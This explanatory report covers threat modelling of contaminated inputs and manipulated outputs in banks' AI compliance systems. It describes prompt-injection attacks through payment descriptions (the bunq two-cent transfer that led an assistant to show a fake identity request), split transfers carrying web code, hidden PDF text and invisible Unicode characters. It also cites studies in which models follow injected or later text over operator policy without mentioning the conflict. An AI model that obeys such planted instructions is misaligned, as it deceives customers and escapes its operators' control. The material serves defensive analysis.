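# Threat modelling of data contamination and output manipulation in AI systems used for regulated compliance

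## The work that compliance AI does and what a threat model is

Compliance is the work of checking that a regulated firm, such as a bank, and its customers obey the law, and of proving this to the authorities. Much of it concerns financial crime. Banks must know who their customers are, refuse business with people and companies under sanctions, watch payments for signs of money laundering (disguising where criminal money came from) and report anything suspicious. Ordinary software has done part of this work for decades. Banks now also use artificial intelligence for some of it, with statistical models scoring customers and payments, and language models extracting facts from documents, summarising cases and drafting reports.

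Data contamination is the entry of false, hostile or corrupted content into the data that a compliance AI system reads or learns from, by attack or by accident. Output manipulation is deliberately causing a wrong output, called an induced error, through what is fed to the system. Threat modelling is a method from software security for working out in advance where such failures can start and what would stop them.

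Estimates of how much of this work AI already does vary. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency for banking rules, reports in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks use AI somewhere in their business. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) looks specifically at money-laundering and identity checks, and finds that 52% of financial firms had AI for these at pilot stage or beyond. Banking Exchange's *Slow advancement of AI poses risks to fincrime defense* covers a 2025 survey of 850 members of ACAMS, a professional body for anti-money-laundering specialists, in which only 18% had implemented AI or machine learning. These surveys had different respondents, and the Cambridge figure includes pilots. Many firms are probably trying these tools, but fewer depend on them.

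### One customer's path through the bank

Suppose a small company that imports machine parts applies for a bank account. The owner uploads a passport, a short video of their face, the company's registration papers and a list of shareholders. Scoring models compare the face with the passport photo and look for signs of tampering, and language models can pull names and dates out of the papers. Another scoring model then gives the company a risk rating, which determines how closely the bank watches it. Bankers call this stage "know your customer", or KYC.

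The next task is sanctions screening, in which the bank compares the company, its owner and its address with official lists of people and firms it may not serve. Such lists, along with tables like country risk ratings, are reference data, the material a bank checks its decisions against. The standard tool is name matching, an old and simple method that OpenSanctions, which compiles sanctions data, calls "the workhorse" of the job in *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026). A typical matching program counts how many letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into another, and scales the count to a score between 0 and 100. However, a trivial difference can change about as many letters as one that indicates a different company. For example, "Havin Bank Ltd" is the same company as "Havin Bank Limited", but "Haven Banking Co." is a different one.

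That example comes from *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), in which two researchers at the US Federal Reserve Board gave such pairs to language models and asked for the same kind of score. Compared with the best letter-counting method, the larger models raised 92% fewer false alarms and caught 11% more true matches, but they were more than ten thousand times slower. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade, in which simple matching settles the easy cases and only the uncertain ones go to a language model. This cut running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy. However, the test was fairly easy. It used organisation names and street addresses from ten countries, mostly English-speaking or Western European, with near-matches that another language model helped to write. It left out personal names because so many on the lists are transliterations,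 so a bank whose customers' names come from Arabic or Russian script can't use these results to estimate its own error rate.

The importer passes and starts trading. Transaction monitoring now checks its payments, using fixed rules for simple patterns and scoring models for looser ones, such as money that leaves almost as soon as it arrives. The research firm Chartis surveyed banks on their use of AI with Hawk, which sells compliance software. AI was in operational use in fraud prevention at 33% of banks, in laundering monitoring at 22%, in sanctions screening at 16%, and in case management and investigations at 12%. Hawk has no reason to understate adoption, so these figures are some evidence that people still do most of the work in the later steps.

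A payment that trips a rule or scores too high raises an alert. Alert triage is the decision whether to close that alert or investigate it. The longer-established AI tool for triage is another scoring model, which ranks alerts by how analysts closed similar ones before. If the alert stays open, an analyst checks past payments, company registers and news stories, and may write to the importer for an explanation. Agents, which are language models that can call tools such as databases and act on the results, have started to do some of this research. First National Bank of Omaha reports that agents halve the time it takes to research fraud, sanctions and laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). That figure is the bank's own and does not measure how many real cases the agents miss.

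When suspicion remains, the bank must file a suspicious activity report, which describes the case to the authorities. A language model can write the first draft for a person to correct and approve. Evidence that banks do this routinely is thin. The Paypers' *New research shows banks investing in AI for FCC programmes*, a summary of the Chartis and Hawk research, reports that banks describe agents as valuable for investigations and for drafting these reports, but this doesn't show how many banks use them.

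Last, the bank sends its supervisor regulatory returns, which are regular tables of figures that include the importer only as part of a total. Fixed calculations suit this job, and language models mostly help with peripheral work, sorting and classifying documents. Still, the EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), which went to 85 banks, lists automated supervisory reporting as a separate AI use, and agents are one of the techniques a bank can select for it. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of the firms most advanced in AI used it for regulatory compliance, which covers more than returns, compared with 34% of the rest.

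### How the models turn input into output

A scoring model takes a row of structured data and returns a number. Many are not exotic: the EBA's *Special topic – Artificial intelligence*, drawing on a spring 2024 survey, puts regression analysis and decision trees among the methods that most EU banks use. Here is a toy version of one common kind, logistic regression, with invented numbers:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −4 + 3a + 2.5b + 0.8c

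Let *a* be the share of incoming money that leaves within two days, *b* the share of payments that go to countries the bank rates as high-risk, and *c* equal 1 if the account is under six months old and 0 otherwise. The importer has a = 0.9, b = 0.4 and c = 1. Then z is 0.5 and the score is 0.62. If the bank investigates every score above 0.6, an analyst looks at the importer.

Now suppose a clerk has typed the wrong rating into the country table, so that *b* is 0. The model's arithmetic is still correct, but z is now −0.5 and the score is 0.38, so nobody reviews the case.

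During training, a program adjusts the weights (3, 2.5 and 0.8) until the scores fit a set of past cases, each with a label such as "suspicious" or "cleared". The label records what an analyst concluded about the customer, which may be wrong. Models such as neural networks replace the weighted sum with a far more complicated function, but they also start from a row of data and past labels.

A language model continues the text it is given by repeatedly computing a probability for each possible next fragment, picking one and adding it to the end. Its training gives it grammar and a great deal of general knowledge but no information about this importer, so banks pair it with a retrieval store, a searchable collection of documents that supplies passages with each question.

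In outline, a program prepares the store by cutting the documents into passages and converting each one into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When an analyst asks who owns the importer's main supplier, the program converts the question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and combines them with the question and the bank's standing instructions into a single text. The language model then continues that text, and the continuation is the answer.

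The search selects passages by their relevance to the question, so it can return a forged letter about the supplier's ownership as easily as a genuine one. The model also receives the bank's instructions and the customer's letter in the same stream of text, with no enforced separation between them.

An agent runs a language model in a loop with tools. The model can output a request, say for the importer's last ninety days of payments. A program carries out the request and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there, perhaps with another request. Some tools only look things up, but others change records, so an agent that misreads a letter may close the alert, whereas a language model on its own would only produce a bad paragraph. By April 2026, 29% of the firms in the Cambridge survey were piloting agents and another 23% were further along, counting all uses and not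 just compliance.

The categories overlap. In Allen and Hatfield's experiment, a language model did a scoring model's job, returning a number from 0 to 100. A defender needs to know what a component takes in, what it puts out, and what happens as a result.

### Why errors in compliance are different

Customers will tell a bank if its software charges them twice, but a launderer won't report that the software let him through. The bank may learn of that mistake years later from the police or a supervisor, or never. Wrongly suspected customers can't fully correct the record either. They will complain if a payment is blocked, but in most countries the law forbids the bank to tell customers that it has reported them, so they may not know there is a report to dispute.

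False alarms take up analysts' hours and prompt angry phone calls every day, but missed cases go unnoticed, so a firm that tunes its system to this lopsided feedback will tend to make it more lenient over time. The feedback also spoils the training data, because a launderer whom nobody caught is recorded as a normal customer. Allen and Hatfield could measure how many true matches each method caught only because they had built the matches themselves. Sanctions matches can at least be built from an official list, but no such list exists for laundering.

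Outputs also stay on record after the decision. The note that closes an alert goes into the customer's file, where the next analyst will find it, and a suspicious activity report is a formal statement to the state. Professionals who use language models seem well aware that outputs can be wrong. Hu, Yao and Lu (2025), in *Towards Human-Centered RegTech*, interviewed 24 people in law, healthcare, finance and other fields, and found that they treated every output as an unverified draft. One analyst complained that this only added to the "auditing" workload. The sample is small, but the complaint points to a real problem, because banks buy these tools to save time and careful checking uses up the time saved.

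In compliance, the people under scrutiny supply much of the evidence. The importer provides the passport, the shareholder list, the invoices, the text in the payment reference and the explanation when the bank asks for one. An honest customer provides the same things in the same way. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that adversaries in finance often shape the inputs through legitimate channels, whereas an attacker on conventional software would look for a bug. Access controls and passwords, which are central to ordinary computer security, don't help much against a customer whom the bank has invited to upload documents.

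### The four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by a group of security practitioners, defines the practice as analysing representations of a system to highlight security and privacy concerns. A representation is usually a diagram of the system's parts and the data that moves between them. Practitioners then answer four questions, which the security consultant Adam Shostack developed between 2006 and 2014: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job?

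Packt's *How To Use This Book*, from the guide to Shostack's textbook, gives the opening question as "What are you building?" In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) now prefers "What are we working on?", because "building" tempts a team to analyse the whole system, including finished parts that are expensive to change, whereas people can fix what they are working on now. Shostack grants that some practitioners worry about threats that appear only when one looks at all the parts together, but thinks that ever-larger views yield fewer findings anyone can act on.

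That advice suits most software but fits a bank less well. The onboarding team, the monitoring team and the team that files reports may each have a sound component and still pass a false shareholder list from one to the next. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the threat model as a whole, even if each team handles its own part in detail.

According to course notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, answering the opening question means listing the users, components, data and trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a party the firm does not control to a component that relies on that data. Examples include the importer's upload page, the feed that delivers sanctions lists, and the connection to an outside AI company. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of firms run internal workflows on other companies' models.

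The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately broad because Shostack wants executives and engineers to answer it without first arguing over what counts as a threat. In compliance, the answers form a chain in which contaminated data enters or the system accepts data outside its tested scope, the system produces an error, and the bank stores and reuses the error. The terms "asset" and "adversary" help make the answers specific. An asset is anything whose loss or corruption would do harm. The main asset here is the correctness of decisions and records, though security people often think first of secrets. An adversary is a person or group who wants the system to fail in a particular way and has some means of causing that failure, so a useful description of one covers goal, access and knowledge.

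Firms often respond to a threat with a control, which is anything that makes a failure less likely, less harmful or easier to notice. Examples include a second source for the shareholder list, a limit on what an agent may change, and an analyst who rechecks a sample of closed alerts. Shostack also lists removing the risky feature, accepting the risk, and transferring it to someone else. Transfer is questionable when the AI comes from a vendor, because the regulator may still hold the firm responsible. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility for AI on the regulated firm, their most common answer, but only 18% of industry respondents did.

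The Manifesto softens the closing question to "Did we do a good enough job?" To answer either version, a bank has to look for its own mistakes rather than wait for complaints.

### Attack and accident on one map

A failure is an attack if somebody intended it, and otherwise an accident. The mistyped country rating was an accident, but an insider with a reason to protect the importer could have deliberately typed the same thing.

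Accidents are a major category. FinTech Global's *EBA: 70% flag high AML risk in FinTech in 2025* reports that more than half of the serious compliance failures in an EBA database came from firms implementing compliance technology badly. Some contamination is well meant. Several professionals interviewed by Hu and colleagues deliberately distorted what they typed into language models to protect client secrets. That is reasonable with a public chatbot, but in a bank's own case system it would give the next reader false facts.

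A false value crosses the same boundary and does the same harm whether it comes from an error or an attack. Comparing it with a second source catches it even when nobody knows the motive, which is often the case at the time. Security teams and data-quality teams usually keep separate lists of attacks and errors, and there is a case for this because they have different skills and an attack may call for the police. However, the EBA's 2026 questionnaire already gives banks a single answer covering both AI malfunction and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a language model will process. The Manifesto also warns against exaggerated attention to adversaries.

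Intent matters when a firm estimates how bad a weakness is. Suppose a system misreads one document in a hundred. If the errors are random, a bank can measure the rate by sampling and perhaps accept it. But if a launderer works out which kind of document the system misreads, they will send only that kind, and the one-in-a-hundred figure will no longer describe the risk. Each boundary on the map therefore needs to record both how often data goes wrong there by accident and what someone could achieve there on purpose.

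## Mapping a compliance system: data flows, attackers and four stages

Once the importer's account is open, the bank monitors its payments. Suppose one payment triggers an alert, and this mid-sized bank uses an AI agent to triage alerts. The bank and the agent are invented, and simpler than real ones.

On Monday the importer receives €48,000 from a company that has never paid it before, and on Tuesday most of the money leaves its account. A scoring model raises an alert. The agent receives the payment messages and uses tools to search the customer's documents, the notes on past cases, the sanctions list and a news service. It then writes a half-page note and recommends closing the alert or escalating it to an investigator. An analyst reads the note and accepts or rejects the recommendation. The note stays in the case file, where the agent will find it the next time the importer triggers an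 alert. Every quarter the data team retrains the scoring model, using the closed and escalated alerts as labels.

### Drawing the map

The easiest place to start is the decision to close or escalate. The team works backwards from it, listing everything the agent read, then who supplied each item, then where that supplier got it, until they reach someone the bank doesn't control, which is where data crosses a trust boundary. A team that starts with a list of all the bank's data feeds will spend weeks on feeds that never reach the agent.

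The team then follows the output forwards, to every place that stores it and every program that reads from those places. In this system, doing so reveals two loops, one through the case notes and one through the training labels. Teams may be tempted to skip this step because the job seems finished once the agent has made its recommendation.

Some inputs need splitting because different people control different parts. The amount and date of a payment are hard to fake, since real money has to move, but the sender can type anything into the reference text.

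| Input | Who can write to it | What that costs them | Who checks it | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment amounts and dates | Whoever sends the money | The money has to move, at least briefly | The payment system | Alert score, agent's note |
| Payment names and reference text | The sender | One cent and a fee | Software checks the format; nobody checks the truth | Agent's note, case file |
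| Customer documents | The customer, and whoever issued the papers | An evening's work for a forgery, and a risk of prosecution | Onboarding staff and a tampering detector, once, at upload | Customer file, risk rating, agent's note |
| Past case notes | Analysts and the agent itself | Nothing for staff; an outsider must get someone to quote them | A reviewer who samples closed cases | Later recommendations, training labels |
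| Sanctions list | The government, the list vendor, the bank's data team | A break-in for an outsider; a keystroke for staff | A program that confirms the file loaded | Every customer and payment the bank screens |
| News | Anyone whose web page the news service picks up | The price of a website or a paid press release | The news service, by methods the bank can't see | Agent's note, case file |

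The payment's sender, whom this bank has never identified, has the easiest way into the system. Several of the checks also test something other than what the agent relies on. Software checks the length and characters of the reference text, but the agent treats the text as evidence of the payment's purpose. Staff examined the shareholder list two years ago to decide whether to open an account, but the agent now uses it to explain a transfer that nobody had in mind then.

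Asking the people responsible for each check when they last rejected something helps to fill in the "who checks it" column. If nobody can remember, the input may be very clean, or the check may be in the procedure manual but not carried out.

The table leaves out the language model itself and the bank's standing instructions to the agent. A change to either can alter how the agent treats every input. The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS) warns in version 3 of its AI Governance Framework that providers may alter a model or its hidden instructions without telling customers, so that outputs drift away from what the firm tested (FINOS, 2026). Both therefore belong on the map, with the provider and the bank's engineers shown as the people who can change them.

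### Who could cause a failure, and how far they reach

The customer usually wants alerts closed. The importer supplies much of the evidence and also decides when to pay, how much and through whom, so it can change the score without making a false statement. It can't edit the sanctions list or the case notes, but an analyst who quotes its letter will put its words into those notes. It can't see the score either, but it learns a little each time a payment goes through or prompts questions. Keeping the model secret gives limited protection because, as Zeng and colleagues report, inputs crafted against a substitute model often work against the real one too.

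A payment counterparty can supply much less text, often only 140 characters in a payment reference, but it needs no account at the bank and no consent from the importer, since anyone with the account number can send money. It may also want the opposite result from the importer. For example, a business rival could send a few cents with a reference meant to look alarming, hoping the bank will investigate the importer. The counterparty can't upload documents, but the importer may forward the counterparty's invoices in good faith.

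Insiders who can close an alert themselves don't need to trick the AI. An analyst can do this for one customer at a time, but staff who maintain the country ratings, the agent's instructions or the training data can affect thousands. Insiders also know the thresholds. If the bank separates duties properly, they can't approve their own changes or erase the log of what they did. In a smaller compliance team, one person may hold enough roles to do both.

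A data or software vendor has the widest reach, because one bad sanctions file affects every bank that loads it. Vendors are seldom hostile, so the realistic cases are a mistake by the vendor or a break-in by someone else. SC Media, summarising security guidance from August 2026, notes that the supply chain for language models includes other companies' models, training data and adapters (add-ons that adjust a model) as well as ordinary software. A list vendor normally can't see the importer's case file, but a company that runs the language model for the bank can see whatever the bank sends it, including the case notes in this example.

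Unlike the other attackers, the compromised agent has no aims of its own. It still belongs on the map because an agent that follows instructions planted in a document can attack downstream systems with the bank's own credentials. Its tools and permissions determine what it can affect. The triage agent can only search and write a note, so it can't change the country ratings. If the bank later lets it close low-value alerts without an analyst, it can affect more, even though the model and inputs are the same.

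Accidents can start anywhere on the map, including places no outsider can reach. A clerk may attach a document to the wrong customer, or last week's sanctions file may load again. Some accidents come from the language model. FINOS lists randomness in how models choose words, which can produce different risk assessments from identical inputs, and documents too long for a model to process in full, so that an important caveat drops out. Accidents have no target, but their effects can still be large or uneven. For example, an overnight model update can affect every alert the next morning.

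### The four stages

The inputs and actors together produce a long list of possible failures. Sorting them into four stages makes the list easier to use, since different controls work at each. At every stage the defender has one question to answer:

- Contamination: could this input be false, hostile or corrupted, and who or what could have made it so?
- Out-of-scope data: did the bank test and approve the system for this kind of input, from this source and place, for this purpose?
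- Induced error: what wrong output could this input cause, and who or what would act on it?
- Persistence: where does the bank store the output, and which later decisions will read it?

This arrangement is for analysis and isn't a published standard, so a supervisor or an outside auditor won't know the names. The third question also applies to accidental errors.

Many incidents skip a stage. Suppose the importer sends a genuine company extract in Georgian, but the bank has tested the agent only on English and German documents. If the agent misreads the owner's name, the incident began with out-of-scope data, without any contamination. A forged English invoice that resembles the thousands used in testing leads straight from contamination to error.

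An error can also appear even when nothing upstream is wrong. FINOS gives a hypothetical case in which a language model summarising a loan application invents a past bankruptcy. Supplying the right documents makes such inventions less likely but doesn't rule them out, because the model combines the documents with what it retained from training. A bank that only checks uploads has no defence against these errors.

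The order can vary too. A false shareholder list may sit in the customer file for two years before the agent draws a wrong conclusion from it. The sequence ends if the analyst rejects a bad recommendation and the system deletes the note, but if the analyst accepts it, the note becomes a contaminated input to the next alert and the sequence starts again. The stages depend on one another, so a bank can't calculate the overall risk by multiplying four separate probabilities.

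### Comparing the map with published catalogues

Several organisations publish catalogues of what can go wrong with AI systems, and a compliance team can use them to look for failures that its own map has missed. The publishers chose their entries in different ways, which affects how much weight the team can put on each catalogue.

The survey by Zeng and colleagues sorts attacks on financial AI into three phases of a system's life: training and updating, deployment and inference (when the model makes decisions), and operation with monitoring and feedback. It lists seventeen types of attack across these phases. Six tamper with training, through either the data or the model updates that firms exchange when they train a model jointly. Four use crafted inputs that a trained model misjudges. Four are forms of prompt injection, ranging from odd characters to instructions hidden in outside documents,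 and three are deepfakes aimed at identity checks. Zeng and colleagues built the list by searching academic databases and keeping papers that described a threat, a mechanism and some evidence.

This gives a bank a detailed view of attacks on scoring models, which catalogues written for language models mostly leave out. But part of the evidence comes from outside finance. For example, the experiments behind one poisoning method used images and text. Zeng and colleagues argue that the method "transfers naturally" to tasks such as laundering detection, which may be true but is still a prediction. They concede that researchers have tested many of the defences only on simplified benchmarks.

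The scheme also omits accidents, and it includes compliance mainly as a constraint on what an attacker can do. Despite the third part's name, all seven attack types in it are prompt injections or deepfakes, which are ways of getting something into the system. The scheme has no separate type for the reuse of a stored error. The closest match is slow poisoning during repeated retraining, which is in the first part. Zeng and colleagues list manipulation that persists across updates as an open problem.

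FINOS covers accidents much better. Its members have grouped risks as operational, security and regulatory, and listed measures against them with cross-references to the EU AI Act, the management standard ISO 42001 and other rules. The cross-references are useful to a compliance department that has to justify each control. One entry, on systems that drift from their business purpose, fits the triage agent closely. It covers hostile text in retrieved documents, outdated or incorrect files in the document store, and answers that go beyond what the firm authorised.

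That last item concerns the scope of the output, while out-of-scope data concerns the input, and a bank needs to check both. FINOS also wrote its framework for generative AI, so conventional money-laundering scores are not its main subject. Its hallucination entry includes a chatbot that wrongly tells staff a type of transaction is exempt from money-laundering reporting. The example is realistic but hypothetical, so a bank can't use it to estimate how often such errors occur.

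### A ranking that uses incident data

In August 2026 OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published a new ranking of risks for applications that use language models, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement, but this time the project also tried to account for how often risks occur in practice. The security company ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort by type. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want a single noisy year of data to outweigh the judgement of hundreds of specialists.

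Prompt injection ranked first in the 2026 OWASP LLM Top 10, although it would have missed the list on incidents alone. Misinformation, meaning wrong output credible enough to influence a decision, ranked seventh. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes it as near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record.

The weights affect the ranking a good deal. Suppose, for illustration, that the project averaged ranks, and that misinformation came ninth in the vote and second in the incidents. Its score would be 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25. With the weights reversed, the score would be 3.75, which might have put misinformation around fourth.

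In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injections to teams fighting them hard, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but attackers may also rarely try, or victims may fail to notice, and the incident data can't distinguish between these explanations. Unnoticed attacks are the most worrying possibility for a bank. Vulnerability databases record software flaws, and a bank that wrongly closed an alert will seldom publish the fact, if it ever finds out. For compliance, the high rank of misinformation in the incident record is therefore more informative than the low rank of prompt injection.

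OWASP's main advice is to assume that somebody will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do when that happens. Excessive agency, the risk of giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third in its ranking. Limiting what the model can do works well for an agent that could delete files or move money. It helps less with alert triage, where the worst thing the agent can do is recommend closing an alert it should escalate. Tighter permissions won't remove that harm, because making recommendations is the agent's job, so the bank also has to check whether the recommendations are right.

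The list does cover one kind of persistence. Invicti explains that an injection that reaches an agent's memory or a retrieval store can affect every later session that reads from it. OWASP covers models that act with tools and memory in a companion list for agents, first published in December 2025, and the triage agent needs both.

### Catalogues of attackers' methods

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a vocabulary of attacks on machine learning in a series of reports numbered AI 100-2. On 9 November 2026 it published a draft that extends the series with a focus on agents, open for comment until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), its experts drew on a literature review, conversations with specialists and their own research. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the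 stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Those last categories are a good template for describing the customer, the counterparty and the others on the bank's map. Shared terms also help when a bank and its vendor need to agree on what "poisoning" means in a contract. The taxonomy is still a draft, so its definitions may change. It also covers attacks only in general terms, so the bank has to work out for itself what an attacker would need to do to write a payment reference, and it needs other sources to cover accidents.

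MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, takes a more practical approach with ATLAS, a database of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank several banks for their contributions, including Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds and Standard Chartered. ATLAS also labels each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means that someone has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting. A bank with little time can use these labels to decide which threats to deal with first.

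ATLAS is growing fast. In September 2025 it held 66 techniques and 46 more specific sub-techniques, or 112 in all. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security company Vectra AI, gives 84 and 56 for that November. The training body EC-Council later counted 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques. MITRE now updates the database every month, so a bank's comparison from a year ago will lack many newer entries. Some of the growth reflects better coverage of agents, and the totals don't measure how often attackers target banks.

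ATLAS describes attacks on AI systems, but most launderers are trying to move money and may never think about the model. MITRE has a separate Fight Fraud Framework for fraudsters' behaviour. The bank would have to combine the two to trace, say, a customer who sets up a shell company, forges its invoices and incidentally misleads the triage agent.

The choice of catalogue affects whether a team notices an ordinary mistake. Suppose an analyst once wrote "supplier verified" in the importer's file after checking a different company with a similar name. The agent reads the note, recommends closing Monday's alert and repeats the claim in a new note. The schemes from Zeng and colleagues, NIST and MITRE describe attacks, so this mistake doesn't fit naturally into them. OWASP's misinformation entry covers the wrong recommendation, and the FINOS entry on incorrect documents covers its cause. The mistake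 also appears on the bank's own map, in the row for past case notes, which the agent helps write and a reviewer only samples. A team is more likely to notice the mistake if it fills in its map before opening the catalogues.

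## Contaminated documents, messages and data feeds

For Monday's alert, the triage agent reads the bank's standing instructions mixed with payment messages and search results. People outside the bank wrote much of this text, and some of them want a particular outcome.

Contaminated text can state something false, such as who owns a supplier, which the model then uses as evidence. It can also contain an instruction, which the model follows as if the bank had written it. Security specialists call this second attack indirect prompt injection because the attacker leaves text where the system will read it instead of talking to the system directly. A bank needs to plan for both, since a filter for hidden commands will not catch a forged invoice that contains none.

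### Why instructions and data mix

Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection. A website would build a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, so a visitor who typed part of a command could make the database run it. Programmers now send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database can't treat the text as a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. A database handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model handles all text in the same way, whoever wrote it. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language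 model.

As a partial substitute, chat software tags each piece of text with its role, such as the operator's instructions, the user's request, a tool result or the model's own reasoning. Developers then train the model to give the operator's text the most authority and tool results the least.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well these tags work inside the model. They wrapped identical web text in each tag and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the text was identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. When the researchers applied the probes to a conversation about gardening, the wording outweighed the tags. Passages of the model's reasoning registered as 85% reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% when the whole conversation was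 tagged as the user's.

The probes also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most. Plain injected commands mostly failed, but commands accompanied by text that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded 56% to 70% of the time. All the models in those attack tests date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

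The more recent *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested harmless conflicts instead of attacks. It gave 14 openly available models incompatible instructions, such as different ways to format a field name, and changed only how each instruction arrived. When two conflicting lines shared a message, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. When the lines were in separate messages, that fell to between 23% and 63%. When an operator's policy at the start conflicted with later text, every Qwen model followed the later text in most cases, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the policy when they acted at all.

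Models may resist a harmful instruction more firmly than a formatting preference, so these percentages don't measure a bank's exposure. It is harder to dismiss the finding that, by the researchers' keyword count, at most 3% of replies to a two-way conflict mentioned the conflict or hedged. An analyst who reads the agent's note may therefore see no sign that the agent followed a sentence in a customer's letter instead of the bank's policy.

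### A two-cent transfer at bunq

bunq is a Dutch online bank whose app includes an AI assistant called Finn. According to bunq (2025), Finn handles about 97% of customer support activity, and the question it answers most often is how much the customer spent on groceries this month. To answer that, the assistant has to look through the customer's transactions. Incoming transfers carry a description that the sender wrote.

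In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their security company, Blue41, tested an attack through that field. The testers sent €0.02 to a target account and put instructions for the assistant in the payment description. They needed no password and no access to the customer's phone. When the customer later asked a routine question, such as a request to see recent transactions, the assistant fetched the records, including the two-cent transfer, and passed them to the language model. The model followed the sender's instructions, and the assistant showed the customer a false request to confirm their identity again.

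This is phishing, but it has advantages over a fraudulent email because the request appeared inside the bank's own app, came from its assistant and could mention the customer's real transactions. The attack was a controlled demonstration, and Vissers and Van hamme describe no real victims.

bunq already had filters in place. Blue41's post shows a crude injection that a filter caught with high confidence, and explains that the successful text resembled ordinary transaction data. Read in isolation, the description gave little reason for suspicion. It became dangerous only when the program combined it with a customer's question, private account data and an assistant that could write to the customer. To catch it beforehand, a filter would have had to predict what the model would do with the text in that setting.

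The testers and bunq discussed four remedies: withholding sender-written fields the model doesn't need, separating data from instructions, restricting links in the assistant's answers, and monitoring its output for anything unusual. They then checked together that the measures bunq introduced had fixed the vulnerability. Vissers and Van hamme don't specify which of the four remedies bunq adopted, or how many variations they tried afterwards.

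The account comes from Blue41, which sells software that monitors AI agents. Its post recommends such monitoring and ends with an invitation to book a call. A later version of the post replaces bunq's name with "a leading European bank". bunq doesn't appear to have published its own account, so Blue41 is the only source for the details.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a similar weakness in the chatbot of the company's own business bank, which it doesn't name. The chatbot could include working web code in its answers, so an attacker's code could run in the customer's logged-in session. Payment references are short and exclude the symbols that such code needs, so the testers split the content across two one-cent transfers, using only permitted characters, and relied on the chatbot to reconstruct it. They were wary of sending many suspicious payments through live systems,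 so in the recorded demonstration they also repeated some of the instructions in their own question. The demonstration therefore doesn't quite prove that the transfers alone were enough.

That bank deployed its fix on the day it acknowledged the report. It now encodes the chatbot's answers so that a browser displays code as plain text. This standard web-security measure works without anyone having to decide which payment references are hostile.

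Both cases involve customer chatbots, but the triage agent reads the same field. A sender who wanted to influence an alert would only have to change what the agent writes in a half-page note, without needing a false login page or any code. That is harder for the bank to recognise as an attack.

### Documents, searches and outside tools

An uploaded document gives an attacker far more space for instructions than a payment reference does. Positive Security also hid instructions in a PDF invoice as white text on a white background. A reader sees a normal invoice, but the program that extracts the text passes the hidden instructions to the model along with the rest.

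Zeng and colleagues list subtler ways to hide text: characters with no width, letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, and invisible tags from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. These can break up a suspicious word so that a filter doesn't match it. They also undermine human review, because the analyst and the model may read different text from the same file.

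News searches bring in text from authors the bank hasn't chosen. The closest measured evidence on how false material affects an agent comes from scientific research. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested three AI agents (Claude, Codex and Gemini) on questions with poisoned data sets. The poisoning succeeded fully in about half of 450 runs and partly in another 10%.

Agents retrieved the data in 91% of runs, and a prompt that called for a critical approach reduced this to 77%. According to the study, the attack's success depended partly on whether an agent retrieved the poisoned data and carried it through the analysis, rather than on any explicit detection of the tampering. News stories differ from data sets, but this finding is a reason to put more effort into choosing which sites a search can reach than into telling the agent to be sceptical.

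Agents can also use tools on servers that other companies run, such as a lookup service for company registers. The server first sends a description of the tool, which the model reads to decide when to use it, and later sends the results. Bank staff may have read the description when they approved the tool, but the vendor can change it afterwards. The bank can store the approved version and block any other until someone has reviewed it. The results are harder to control because they change with every query, and an entry in a company register often repeats what the company wrote about itself.

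### Poisoning a retrieval store

A hostile payment reference mostly affects the account that receives it, but a false document in a shared retrieval store can affect everyone who asks about its subject. The attack succeeds only if the search selects the false passage and the model then bases its answer on that passage rather than the genuine ones.

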